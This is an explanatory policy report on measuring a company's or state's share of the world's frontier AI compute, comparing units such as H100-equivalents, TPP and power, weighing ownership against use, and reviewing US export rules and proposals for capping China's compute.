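# Measuring an Actor's Share of the World's Frontier AI Compute

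## What has to be measured, and why it is hard

Frontier AI compute is the computing power suited to the most advanced AI work. An actor's share is the fraction of the world's total that one company or state holds on a given date. A share cap would limit that fraction to, say, 20% or 30%. Whoever applies the cap needs a measurement they can defend when a company or state over the limit disputes it.

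Measuring an actor's share means counting AI chips, the processors built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* why chips are easier to count than the other ingredients of AI. Large AI projects need thousands of chips in buildings that use a lot of power, which are hard to hide. Two users cannot use the same computing power at the same time, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. Chips also have measurable specifications, and very few firms can make them. The paper concludes that computing power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified". That is fair for a single chip, or for a cluster whose owner allows inspection, but calculating a share requires the same measurement for every owner in the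 world at once, including those who would rather not take part.

### From designer to developer

Several companies handle a chip before it is used to train a model. Nvidia designs its GPUs and Google its TPUs, but neither company manufactures them. TSMC, a Taiwanese firm that makes chips to other companies' designs, does most of that work. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) puts its output at about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only ASML builds. Finished chips often go to a server assembler, which mounts them in the machines that a data center installs. The data center's owner is usually a hyperscaler (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft or Oracle) or a smaller cloud company such as CoreWeave.

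Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, are at the end of the chain. Google DeepMind is part of a company that owns chips, and it uses that company's supply. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the compute they use, according to *AI Chip Owners*, a set of running estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI.

Chips are easier to count at the start of this supply chain, because nearly all of them pass through TSMC, but their final user may be unknown at that point. The user is clear once the chips reach a developer, but by then they are spread across many sites and rental contracts. Nvidia and other vendors in the middle of the chain record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be the assembler, so a chip can count as sold weeks or months before anyone switches it on.

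This deployment lag substantially affects estimates of how much compute is in use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 had the combined computing power of roughly 20 million Nvidia H100s. If chips enter use one quarter after sale, the equivalent of about 16 million H100s was running at that time. If they take two quarters, it was about 12 million.

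### The share as a fraction

Written out, the quantity is simple:

share on date *t* = (actor's frontier compute on date *t*) ÷ (world's frontier compute on date *t*)

The numerator and denominator need the same date because the total grows so fast. Epoch estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025. They also need the same rule about what counts. Suppose a company had bought the equivalent of 5 million H100s by the end of that year. Its share of all the chips sold by then was 25%. If its purchases are divided by the 16 million H100-equivalents that were running, its share appears to be 31%, because the denominator leaves out everyone's newest purchases while the numerator includes the company's own.

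The fraction is also awkward as a legal limit because a company's share depends on how much compute everyone else has. If rivals scrapped old chips equivalent to 3 million H100s, the imaginary company would go from 25% to 29% without buying anything. If the world total instead tripled again while the company added nothing, its share would fall to about 8%. Neither the company nor a regulator could tell from the company's records alone whether it was over the limit.

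Both parts of the fraction need a definition before they need data. The decisions come in roughly this order:

1. **The unit.** A plain count of chips would treat an old processor like a new one. Epoch converts to H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same rated 8-bit speed. One of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3.
2. **The holder.** Compute might belong to whoever owns the chips or to whoever uses them. By ownership OpenAI had next to nothing at the end of 2025; by use, Epoch's estimate is 10% to 15% of everything then running. For a state, the choice is between chips on its soil and chips that its companies own anywhere.
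3. **The world total.** Someone has to say which chips are good enough to count as "frontier", and whether to include those in transit or in storage.
4. **The evidence.** Public estimates are available now. Official records would be better, but for the most part somebody would first have to create them.
5. **The margin.** Every figure will carry an error, and a ruling needs a policy on how much error it can bear.

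A government needs to decide whom its cap applies to before it collects records. If it builds a register of chip owners and later decides that the cap applies to users, it will have collected the wrong records.

### How concentrated ownership is

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers together owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Google alone had about a quarter of the world total, and all Chinese companies together had just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Everyone other than the hyperscalers and Chinese companies had a little under a quarter.

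The 71% is the combined share of five competitors, so a cap on individual companies would not apply to it directly. It also measures ownership rather than use, and four of the five rent out part of what they own. The world total counts only chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon, and Epoch's data do not cover every owner.

Estimates for past dates can also change. An earlier Epoch AI newsletter put the same five companies' share at about two-thirds, up from around 60% at the start of 2024. Some of the gap between that 60% and the later figure of 63% for early 2024 may be rounding, and the rest would be revision.

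There also seems to be no newer estimate of the hyperscalers' share, since Epoch AI's *Data Insights* include none up to 3 December 2026. A November entry does give a growth rate for compute capacity, 2.6 times in a year. If the 20 million H100e of late 2025 grew at that rate, the total is now about 52 million. Most of that arrived after the 71% estimate was made, which makes the estimate a weak basis for a ruling. The five companies' share would now be 64% if they bought 60% of the new chips, and 77% if they bought 80%.

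### Share caps and "compute caps"

"Compute cap" is an established phrase, but it usually means something other than a limit on an actor's share of compute. Sastry and colleagues' paper uses it for physical limits on the networking between chips, and separately discusses a "compute quota", a limit on how much AI compute the world's factories may produce each year. *Taking control* (2023) recommended a "global compute cap" that would forbid any AI system above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps used in training). *Keep the Future Human* gives example caps of 10²⁷ FLOP for training a model and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running one. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), also relies on fixed limits, which its members would verify by tracking chips.

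To enforce a fixed limit, an inspector needs to measure only the actor it applies to, but fixed limits become outdated as chips improve and the world's compute grows. A fixed ceiling on computing power becomes a smaller share of the world total. An H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, so a ceiling of 10²⁰ corresponds to about 50,000 H100s. That was a quarter of one percent of the world's sold compute at the end of 2025, and it would be under a tenth of one percent if the world total tripled again. A fixed number of chips, on the other hand, allows more computing power as chips improve. The House Select Committee on China (2025) raised this objection to a reported limit of 500,000 advanced chips a year for the United Arab Emirates, and asked for agreements in terms of total computing power instead. A cap on an actor's share adjusts automatically as the world total grows,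 but enforcing it requires measuring the whole world's compute.

No law appears to cap any company's share of the world's compute, and nobody appears to have published a detailed proposal for one. AI Now Institute's *Computational Power and AI* (2023) raised the concern behind such a cap, arguing that access to compute cements the control of firms that already dominate the technology industry. The closest approaches to a share cap apply to countries rather than companies, and come from the US debate over selling chips to China.

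In August 2025 Representative John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on China, urged the Commerce Department to hold China's total AI compute to 10% of the American total, a plan laid out in the committee's *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI*. Chip sales would stop whenever the American lead fell below ten to one and resume when it recovered. In *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) preferred a target of about eight or nine to one. Both proposals compare only the two countries, but their ratios are easy to convert to shares of world compute if the American share is known. In a December 2025 letter, the House Select Committee on China (2025) put that share at roughly 75%, so Moolenaar's rule would hold China to about 7.5% of the world total.

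The rule is hard to apply because the ratio is hard to measure. Phillips-Robins and Tan put the current ratio somewhere between nine and twelve to one. Moolenaar's threshold falls inside that range, so nobody could tell from their estimate whether the rule would allow sales. Epoch's figures imply a higher ratio of about thirteen to one, based on 71% for five American companies and just over 5% for China, without counting any other American owners. Smuggled chips, which Epoch leaves out, may explain part of the difference. Moolenaar has since proposed a narrower target. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 8306* (2026), which Moolenaar introduced in April, drops the limit on China's total and would set a rolling standard for the chips that American firms may sell, pegged to what China can already make.

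Moolenaar had also suggested limiting shares by location. In June 2025, *The US Must Win the AI Race*, from the House Select Committee on China, proposed that no more than 49% of advanced American compute be located overseas, and no more than 10% in countries that are not treaty allies.

One relative limit became law, but it governs sales, not holdings. As the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) summarizes it, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires exporters of certain chips to certify that the total processing performance (TPP) shipped to China and Macau is below 50% of that shipped to American customers for use in the United States. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation.

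Analysts disagree about what the ratio permits, even though it is fixed in a legal text. The think tank CNAS (2026) assumed that Nvidia had sold two million of its H200 chips, 85% of them to American customers, and halved the result to get 850,000 for China. If the government licensed every type of chip that the rule newly allows, the total could reach the equivalent of 2.3 million. Phillips-Robins and Tan mention up to 2 million sales. Much of this spread comes from the choice of which chips to count, which can't be settled with sales data.

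Limits of this kind have a much older precedent in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which held the British, American and Japanese battle fleets to a ratio of 5:5:3 by tonnage. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* argues that AI has no equivalent of tonnage, because a model's parameter count is a poor guide to what the model can do. That is a strong objection to a treaty on capabilities. It is weaker against a share cap, which counts hardware and can use rated computing speed roughly as the naval treaty used tonnage. Two actors with equal compute may still have unequal capabilities, however, and even a perfect measurement of shares would not remove that doubt.

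### Who wants the figure, and what each can see

A national regulator would want to know a company's share to decide whether the company may acquire more compute. It can require domestic companies to report what they hold. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies with large computing clusters to report each cluster's location and total computing power to the US government. A regulator can therefore measure a company's own compute well, at least for domestic companies, but it can measure the world total only poorly, since much of that compute may lie beyond its reach. Moolenaar proposed a yearly estimate from the intelligence agencies. Phillips-Robins and Tan object that those agencies are not set up to answer commercial questions of this sort, and that a mistake in an annual figure would lead to wrong decisions for a year.

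A treaty body would need this figure to assure each member that the others were complying. It would see only what its members let it see, and the United Nations brief warns that self-reporting cannot replace outside verification. Counting chips at TSMC would cover most of the supply, but production elsewhere is harder to measure. The Trump administration estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000.

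Outside researchers want to follow the trend and give the public an independent figure. They cannot compel anyone to disclose data, but they can study any country. Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026) describes how they fill the gaps. For Nvidia's chips, they use company disclosures, analysts' estimates and capital spending. For other chips, they use simple attribution, assigning every Ascend chip to "China" as a block. Direct observation covers less compute. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* included 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI compute.

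Estimates of who uses the chips are more uncertain than estimates of who owns them, because companies seldom publish how they divide their chips among internal teams and paying customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives each of five developers a 90% interval, which is a range that Epoch AI believes has a 90% chance of containing the true value. For Google DeepMind at the end of 2025, the interval runs from about 1.0 million to 2.5 million H100e.

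## Choose the unit of computing power

An actor's share depends heavily on the unit. Two fleets that are equal in one unit can make up 72% and 28% of their combined total in another. The possible units are the number of chips, their rated speed in H100-equivalents, total processing performance (TPP), IT power, money spent, and the work the chips actually do.

The number of chips is the easiest of these units to audit, since an inspector needs little more than serial numbers and a look inside the racks, but it is also the crudest. Amazon had deployed 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips by early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), while Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave had about 497,000 Nvidia GPUs running at the end of 2025. Amazon's lead is nearly three to one by number of chips but less than 1.2 to one by total rated speed, because a Trainium2 has only two-thirds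 of an H100's rated speed, while CoreWeave's newest GPUs have about two and a half times an H100's.

A cap on the number of chips would favor whoever bought the most powerful ones, and chips are becoming more powerful anyway. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the number of Google TPUs shipped by its manufacturing partner Broadcom rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while their combined computing power doubled. The word "chip" also needs a definition. Nvidia's GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 GPUs, so the server cabinet called the GB200 NVL72 holds 36 superchips and 72 GPUs. Epoch AI finds that people in the industry who mention "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 GPUs. A regulator who took them to mean superchips would count twice as many GPUs as they meant.

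### Rated speed: H100e and TPP

H100-equivalents correct for the size of the chip:

H100e = number of chips × 8-bit operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

A chip's value in H100 equivalents is its speed divided by the H100's speed, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second. A Trainium2 performs 1,299 trillion, so it counts as 0.66 H100s. A B200 in a GB200 rack counts as 2.53. The total for a mixed fleet is the number of chips of each type multiplied by that type's value, summed over all types.

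Both inputs are easy to check, because one is a count and the other comes from a published data sheet. However, Nvidia normally quotes speeds "with sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero. This doubles the quoted speed, to 3,958 trillion operations per second for the H100, but most AI work cannot use it. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* uses "dense" speeds, which exclude the shortcut, for every maker. Halving Google's figures but not Nvidia's would make the shares badly wrong.

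TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the operations, so an H100 scores 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. At 16 bits it runs half as fast, so its score is the same. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the US rule uses the highest score. For any chip that scores highest at 8 bits, TPP is H100e multiplied by 15,832, and the two units give identical shares. A chip that runs 16-bit operations as fast as 8-bit ones gets twice as much credit under TPP as under H100e.

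TPP's advantage is that a government already collects it. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, requires companies seeking licences to export AI chips to state the total TPP of each item. It has also used TPP to set a quantity limit in its *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*, which, as of February 2025, let exporters send a single recipient up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or just under 1,700 H100s.

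Neither unit includes a chip's memory or its connections to other chips, and manufacturers can exploit this. According to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, Nvidia designed its H20 to comply with the American thresholds. The H20 has less than half the H100's rated speed but at least as much memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its own memory. Bandwidth matters most when a model is producing text, because the chip has to read the model's parameters again for each new word or part of a word. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* warns that limited memory bandwidth can slow down a chip with a high advertised speed. Epoch AI therefore describes its conversions as approximate, and most accurate for training, where arithmetic speed is usually the limit.

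Customers pay for memory. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, and each chip counts as exactly one H100e. But in an August 2025 survey by SemiAnalysis, which Epoch AI cites, the H100 rented for $1.30 an hour and the H200 for $1.60.

A unit based on rated speed also becomes outdated. American export controls once measured computers in millions of theoretical operations per second. By 2006 the agencies in charge had concluded that this no longer worked, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The government replaced the old formula because it rated machines built from cheap, widely available processors as highly as specially built supercomputers. The government also rewrote the main thresholds of its October 2022 AI chip rules a year later, in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*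 (2023).

### Converting power to compute

Companies that keep their chip purchases quiet will often announce their megawatts. CoreWeave published its power capacity every quarter in 2025, but not its number of GPUs. Turning megawatts into computing power takes three steps:

IT power = number of chips × server watts per chip × 1.14

building power = IT power × PUE

H100e = IT power ÷ IT watts per chip × H100e per chip

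The server watts cover the chip and its share of the rest of the server, such as ordinary processors, memory and internal links. The factor of 1.14 adds the equipment between servers, mainly network switches. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is building power divided by IT power, and it accounts for cooling, lighting and electrical losses.

A B200 in a GB200 cabinet draws 1,200 W. Its share of the server raises that to about 1,830 W, and the network equipment raises it to about 2,090 W. With a PUE of 1.4, the building needs about 2,900 W for each GPU. Epoch AI multiplies the three overheads to get 2.44, so about 41% of the building's peak power reaches the GPUs. An H100 draws 700 W by itself, 1,275 W with its server, and about 1,454 W with the network.

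CoreWeave has disclosed enough to test the formula. At the end of 2024 it had over 250,000 Nvidia GPUs and 360 MW of active power, according to NBC San Diego's report on its stock-market filing. That is 1,440 W per GPU, but the average includes older chips. Epoch AI therefore subtracts the previous year's totals of 53,000 GPUs and 70 MW, which leaves 197,000 GPUs and 290 MW added during 2024, or 1,472 W per GPU. Nearly all of the new GPUs were H100s or H200s, for which the formula gives 1,454 W, about 1% less.

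The calculation assumes that CoreWeave retired none of its 2023 GPUs and that its 360 MW figure refers to IT power. The second assumption looks safe because, if the figure were building power, even a low PUE of 1.2 would leave about 1,230 W of IT power per GPU, less than the server alone needs.

Other companies' megawatt figures are more ambiguous, and the difference between building power and computing power affects shares. By default, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for everyone else. Suppose a hyperscaler and a smaller company each report 1,000 MW of building power. The hyperscaler then has 833 MW for computing and the smaller company has 714 MW, a split of 54 to 46.

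Metered electricity consumption would give yet another result. According to Epoch AI, AI data centers typically draw 60% to 80% of their capacity on average, because chips stand idle or need maintenance. If two companies had identical capacity but one ran at 60% and the other at 80%, the first would appear to hold only 43% of their combined total. A cap on capacity therefore has to use peak IT power rather than metered consumption.

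### Two firms with 1,000 MW each

Suppose two firms own all the world's AI chips and each has 1,000 MW of IT power, so each holds 50% by power. The first uses only Trainium2, which provides about 754 H100e per megawatt on Epoch AI's figures. The second uses a mix of Nvidia chips and TPUs that provides about 977. By rated speed, the first firm has about 754,000 H100e (44%) and the second has about 977,000 (56%). The second firm would therefore breach a 55% cap measured by rated speed but be well within one measured by power.

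The 44% estimate is uncertain because Amazon has not published official power specifications for Trainium2 servers and the exact mix of chips in the other fleet is a guess. Epoch AI allows for errors of roughly 15% to 25% in either direction on the two conversion rates. If those errors are independent, the 90% interval for the first firm's share runs from about 37% to 51%. An inspector who could count the chips would avoid this problem, because total rated speed can be calculated directly from the count.

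The generation of a chip can matter more than who made it. A firm that filled 1,000 MW with H100s would have about 690,000 H100e, while a firm that filled the same capacity with GB200 cabinets would have 1.21 million. The two firms would split their combined computing power 36 to 64, even though they had equal power capacity. Replacing old chips with new ones is therefore an obvious way around a cap on power, since a firm could gain much more computing power without using another megawatt. According to Epoch AI, for instance, OpenAI's power capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025, but its computing power grew about fourfold each year.

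The conversion therefore requires knowing which chips are in the building, and that information is often missing. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on the company's platform and notes that some developers leave their hardware out of their documentation. The Chinese developer DeepSeek is widely reported to train on Huawei chips but has not disclosed any use of them in its documentation.

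### Money spent

Spending is an attractive unit because auditors already check company accounts. But those accounts seldom separate AI chips from other equipment, and some buyers get more compute per dollar than others. Hyperscalers pay around 5% to 10% less than smaller cloud companies for Nvidia servers. Google doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin on its own TPUs, and SemiAnalysis estimates that its latest ones cost 44% less per hour to own and run than Nvidia's GB200s of similar rated speed. A cap on spending would favour companies that make their own chips and give them a reason to set a low internal price for those chips.

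The comparison between OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2025 shows how much the choice of unit can matter. Anthropic's reported spending on cloud compute that year was 42% of OpenAI's. Its power capacity was about 75% of OpenAI's, and its computing power in H100e was 68% by Epoch AI's estimates. Some of the gap between the spending figure and the other two comes from timing, since spending covers the whole year and the others describe its last day. Anthropic's greater use of cheaper chips from Amazon and Google probably explains some of the rest.

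Prices also change too fast to base a legal limit on them. The August 2025 survey implies rents of $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour. In a deal that began in October 2026, Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs. If those are Blackwells, the generation that includes the B200, the rent is about $4.50 per H100e-hour. Contract terms differ, but a company's measured share should not triple for the same computing power because it signed its lease a year later.

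The price of buying hardware has been steadier. Epoch AI estimates that servers and networks cost $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power, and finds that the cost of AI chips per watt has hardly changed from one generation to the next. Capital spending is therefore a rough proxy for power and, like power, misses improvements in efficiency.

### Work actually done

In principle, the ideal unit would be useful output, such as the amount of text a fleet can generate in an hour, because it would reflect memory, networking and software together. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) proposed an index for Epoch AI that goes some way towards this by comparing chips on memory and communication between chips as well as operations per second. Li reported in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year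 on this index, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times. Using the index would give owners of the newest chips a larger share.

Direct benchmarks can give even larger differences. The research firm Artificial Analysis tests how many AI agents a system can run at once per megawatt of power. Nvidia announced that its GB300 cabinets ran up to 20 times as many per megawatt as its Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. By rated 8-bit speed, a megawatt of GB300s has only about 1.7 times as much computing power as a megawatt of H200s. Forkast reported that in the Artificial Analysis test, the GB300 ran 91,507 agents per megawatt and AMD's MI355X ran 3,551. But Artificial Analysis set up the AMD system without a submission from AMD, so some of that gap may reflect differences in software tuning.

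Tuning is a serious problem for a regulator. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*, which describes a rival benchmark, says that fixed tests soon become obsolete and that entrants often submit software built for the test. Those entrants want high scores, but a company close to its cap would want a low score and could get one by running poor software during an inspection.

If the regulator measured real output instead of test results, it would need access to confidential workloads, and idle chips would not count. A company could stay under such a cap while holding a large reserve of idle chips, then switch them on whenever it liked. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centers, thinks average utilization is probably closer to 70% than 100%.

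### Fewer bits, or faster memory

A unit based on rated speed also needs to specify a number format, because a chip can do more operations per second on shorter numbers. Formats have been getting shorter for this reason. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) still compared machines by 16-bit speed. To the best of Epoch AI's knowledge, most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers, and 4-bit formats are more likely to be used when a model is answering users than in training.

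A firm that owned a million H200s would have the same holdings in H100e as one that owned 395,000 B200s in GB200 cabinets, but their chips would perform differently. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists memory bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second for each H200 and 8 for each B200. The B200 is also twice as fast at 4 bits as at 8, while the H200 has no 4-bit circuits and so gains no speed from the lower precision.

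| Unit | Firm with H200s | Firm with B200s |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 72% | 28% |
| IT power | 64% | 36% |
| Memory bandwidth | 60% | 40% |
| Rent at August 2025 prices | 55% | 45% |
| Rated 8-bit speed, or TPP | 50% | 50% |
| Rated 4-bit speed | 33% | 67% |

With a cap of 62%, the first firm would breach it by chip count or by power, and the second by 4-bit speed. Neither would breach it by any of the other measures. The TPP share stays at 50% even if both firms switch to 4-bit work, because the shorter bit length cancels out the B200's extra speed. TPP is therefore a stable measure, but it would understate the second firm's position if 4-bit arithmetic became standard.

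The change will probably be gradual. Past number formats took three to four years to come into wide use, according to Epoch AI. In December 2025, the Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* found no evidence that anyone was using Blackwell's low-precision features at scale, though it expected that some might in 2026.

### A primary unit and a check

Rated speed is the most defensible primary unit. A regulator can calculate it from a list of chips without seeing anyone's software or contracts, and it does not change with prices. TPP suits the legal text because exporters already report it, and dividing TPP by 15,832 converts it to H100e, the unit most public estimates use.

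The regulator would need to publish its own table of ratings instead of accepting manufacturers' advertised figures. The table would specify whether ratings assume sparsity and list versions of a chip separately. The standard B200, for example, is about a tenth slower than the B200 in a GB200 cabinet. A review every two or three years could catch a change of number format, or a chip like the H20 whose rating understates its usefulness.

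IT power works well as a second unit because it comes from different evidence. A company that leaves chips off its list still has to supply them with electricity. Suppose it declares 500,000 H200s at one campus, for which the formula predicts about 727 MW of IT power. If the campus turns out to have 1,000 MW, the other 273 MW could run about 130,000 undeclared B200s, which would add about 330,000 H100e to the 500,000 declared.

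The check only detects large discrepancies. Epoch AI's range for the 1.14 factor is about 1.00 to 1.35, so the declared chips could account for 638 to 861 MW. A campus with 1,000 MW would justify an inspection, but one with 800 MW could be consistent with the declaration.

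## Decide whose compute it is

At the end of 2025, Google held 10%, 14%, 21% or 25% of the world's AI compute, depending on which chips one counts as Google's. All four figures use the same unit, H100e, and the same estimate of Google's fleet.

An ownership rule assigns each chip to whoever holds legal title to it. A right-of-use rule assigns it to whoever has a contract to run work on it, so a rented chip counts as the tenant's. A control rule assigns it to the company that decides what the chip does from day to day. Any of these can be combined with a group rule, which treats a parent company and all its subsidiaries as one actor.

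Epoch AI estimates that Google, including its parent company Alphabet, had bought 4.98 million H100e by the end of 2025, and that about 3.4 million of them were running. Roughly half of the running chips served Google Cloud, which rents chips to outsiders but also runs Google's own Gemini models for business customers. The other half did Google's internal work. Google DeepMind used some of each half.

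| What counts as Google's | H100e | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Every chip the group has bought | 5.0 million | 25% |
| The group's running chips | 3.4 million | 21% |
| Running chips, minus those serving outside cloud customers | 2.3 million | 14% |
| Chips that DeepMind uses | 1.6 million | 10% |

The 25% is a share of the 20 million H100e sold by then, and the other percentages are shares of the roughly 16 million that were running. Google would exceed a 20% cap by either measure of ownership but fall well below it by either measure of use.

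### Labs inside larger companies

A cap on DeepMind alone would require separating its compute from the rest of Google's, and nobody outside Google can do that with confidence. Epoch AI tries to count the compute DeepMind uses for research and for running its models, while excluding "core business" such as ad recommendations. It admits that it does not know how much of DeepMind's work supports that core business.

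Meta presents the same problem. It had about 1.7 million H100e running at the end of 2025, and its lab, Meta Superintelligence Labs, may have used anywhere from a third to four-fifths of them. Meta used the rest mostly to choose which posts and advertisements to show people. Its recommendation systems are also large neural networks trained on thousands of GPUs, so an inspector could not easily tell the two kinds of work apart by looking at the hardware.

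A parent company could also exploit the boundary by moving a research team out of the lab on paper, or by keeping chips in the advertising division and lending them to the lab before a big training run. A group rule makes such moves pointless because they don't change the group's total.

Google can reassign its own chips to DeepMind without asking anyone, so a group rule can reasonably count them, despite the objection that some have nothing to do with frontier AI. Google cannot reassign chips it has promised to a cloud customer, at least until the contract ends. Counting only the chips the group could put to its own use gives the 14% in the table, which seems a fair measure of what Google could devote to AI.

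### Companies that rent

An ownership rule gives OpenAI and Anthropic shares close to zero, since they rent nearly all their chips. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100e and Anthropic 1.19 million, or about 11% and 7% of all AI compute then running. A group rule would not change their ownership shares, since the companies they rent from are not their parents or subsidiaries. A cap on ownership alone would therefore let either developer rent as much compute as it could pay for.

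A control rule doesn't fully resolve this, because several companies can each control part of a data center. Amazon owns the Project Rainier campus in Indiana, where Epoch AI estimates that about 700,000 Trainium2 chips were installed by the end of 2025. Anthropic is presumably the main or only user. Amazon could cut off the electricity, while Anthropic decides which models to train. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acknowledged the difficulty in its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). One party may own the building, another the chips, and others may guard the site, secure the software or use the compute. A legal text would have to specify which kind of control it means. For a share cap, the most relevant kind is the power to choose the workload, which the tenant usually holds.

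The Colossus campuses near Memphis, Tennessee, show how quickly a site's user can change while its owner stays the same. SpaceX owns Colossus 1, which has over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, or about 280,000 H100e. Its own AI lab, SpaceXAI, used the site until May 2026, when Anthropic agreed to rent all of it and part of the newer Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. Colossus 1 alone added compute equal to 24% of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025, but a record of owners would still list that compute under SpaceX.

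SpaceX's fleet at the two campuses was about 1.4 million H100e in mid-2026. Without Colossus 1, SpaceXAI had at most 1.1 million of that. Google's October lease of SpaceX GPUs would take away roughly another 280,000 if the GPUs are Blackwells. SpaceX would still own 1.4 million H100e in this fleet but use about 800,000, not counting any chips added since.

A company's used compute is what it owns, plus what it rents from others, minus what it rents out. Google, for example, rents compute from SpaceX and rents out compute to Anthropic, so counting everything it owns and everything it rents from others would overstate its used compute.

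Outside investors complicate ownership further. Suppose investors own 40% of a campus like Colossus 2 through a separate company, which leases every chip to SpaceX. Dividing the chips by ownership share would credit the investors with compute they may be unable to use. Twenty equal investors would each have 2% of the campus, and 40% of it would effectively escape the cap. Assigning the whole campus to the majority owner is simpler, but it encourages developers to hold only 49% of the campuses they use. A use test avoids both problems here because it assigns every chip to SpaceX, which holds the lease.

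### Models on a cloud partner's platform

When a developer rents a whole data center, there is little doubt about who is using it. The user is much less clear when a cloud company offers the developer's model as one of its own services. For example, a bank might use an OpenAI model through Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft owns the chips, runs the model on them and bills the bank. OpenAI made the model, but it may have no right to use those chips for anything else.

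OpenAI and Anthropic have different financial arrangements for this kind of service. Anthropic pays for the compute, records all the revenue as its own, and then pays the cloud company a share. OpenAI did not pay for the compute, and before 2026 it recorded only 20% of the revenue from models that Microsoft hosted. Since a renegotiation in April 2026, it has received no share.

Epoch AI follows the companies' own accounting, so its estimate for Anthropic includes the compute that cloud providers use to host Anthropic's models, but its estimate for OpenAI probably leaves out such compute. Microsoft's hosting of OpenAI models may have used up to about 25% as much compute as OpenAI's own fleet.

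For Anthropic the figure is nearer 10%, which Epoch AI estimates from payments and revenue. Anthropic reportedly paid its cloud partners $360 million in revenue shares in 2025. If the partners kept 20% to 40% of what customers paid, sales through them came to roughly $1 billion, or 20% to 25% of Anthropic's revenue from running models. Running models took less than half of Anthropic's compute spending, and research and training took the rest, so the hosted services accounted for about a tenth of the total. The proportion may have grown since. OpenAI estimated in early 2026 that applying OpenAI's accounting method would cut Anthropic's revenue by about a quarter.

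Following the companies' accounts makes Anthropic look larger relative to OpenAI than any consistent rule would. Leaving out hosted models for both companies lowers the ratio of Anthropic's compute to OpenAI's from 68% to about 61%. Including them for both lowers it to about 55%, if Microsoft's hosting was at the top of Epoch AI's range. In that case, OpenAI's share of the world's running compute rises from 11% to nearly 14%, which would exceed a 12% cap.

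Revenue is a poor basis for attributing compute because two companies can renegotiate it whenever they like. Under that rule, the April 2026 agreement would have removed all of Microsoft's hosting from OpenAI's total, even if every chip kept running the same models. Attributing to developers every chip that runs their models would be worse, since a developer that publishes its model for download cannot know how many people are running it.

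It is better to count the chips toward the company that could switch them to other work. They belong in the developer's total if it could take them back for research, and in the cloud company's if only the cloud company could reassign them. This rule suits a cap meant to limit how much compute one company can direct. A cap meant to limit how widely one company's models are used would need to count the compute that runs those models toward the developer's total, whoever controls the chips. In either case, companies should report hosted compute on a separate line so that a regulator can apply the same rule to all of them.

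### The AI Diffusion rule

US export regulators have already tried to define a company's total compute. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published on January 15, 2025 and usually called the AI Diffusion rule, limited where "universal validated end users" could put their AI chips. These were companies from the United States and a list of close allies that could apply in advance for approval to receive chips for their data centers abroad.

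BIS set the limits as shares of the company's own compute. An approved company could place no more than 25% of its total outside the listed countries, and no more than 7% in any one country off the list. An American company also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States. The calculation was:

share outside listed countries = TPP of the company's controlled chips outside those countries ÷ TPP of all its controlled chips

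Controlled chips are those fast enough to fall under a particular export category, and the rule counted all those "owned by the entity and all its subsidiary and parent entities". An American company with 4 million H100e could have put up to 1 million outside the listed countries, but at most 280,000 in any one country there, so it would have needed at least four of those countries to use its full allowance.

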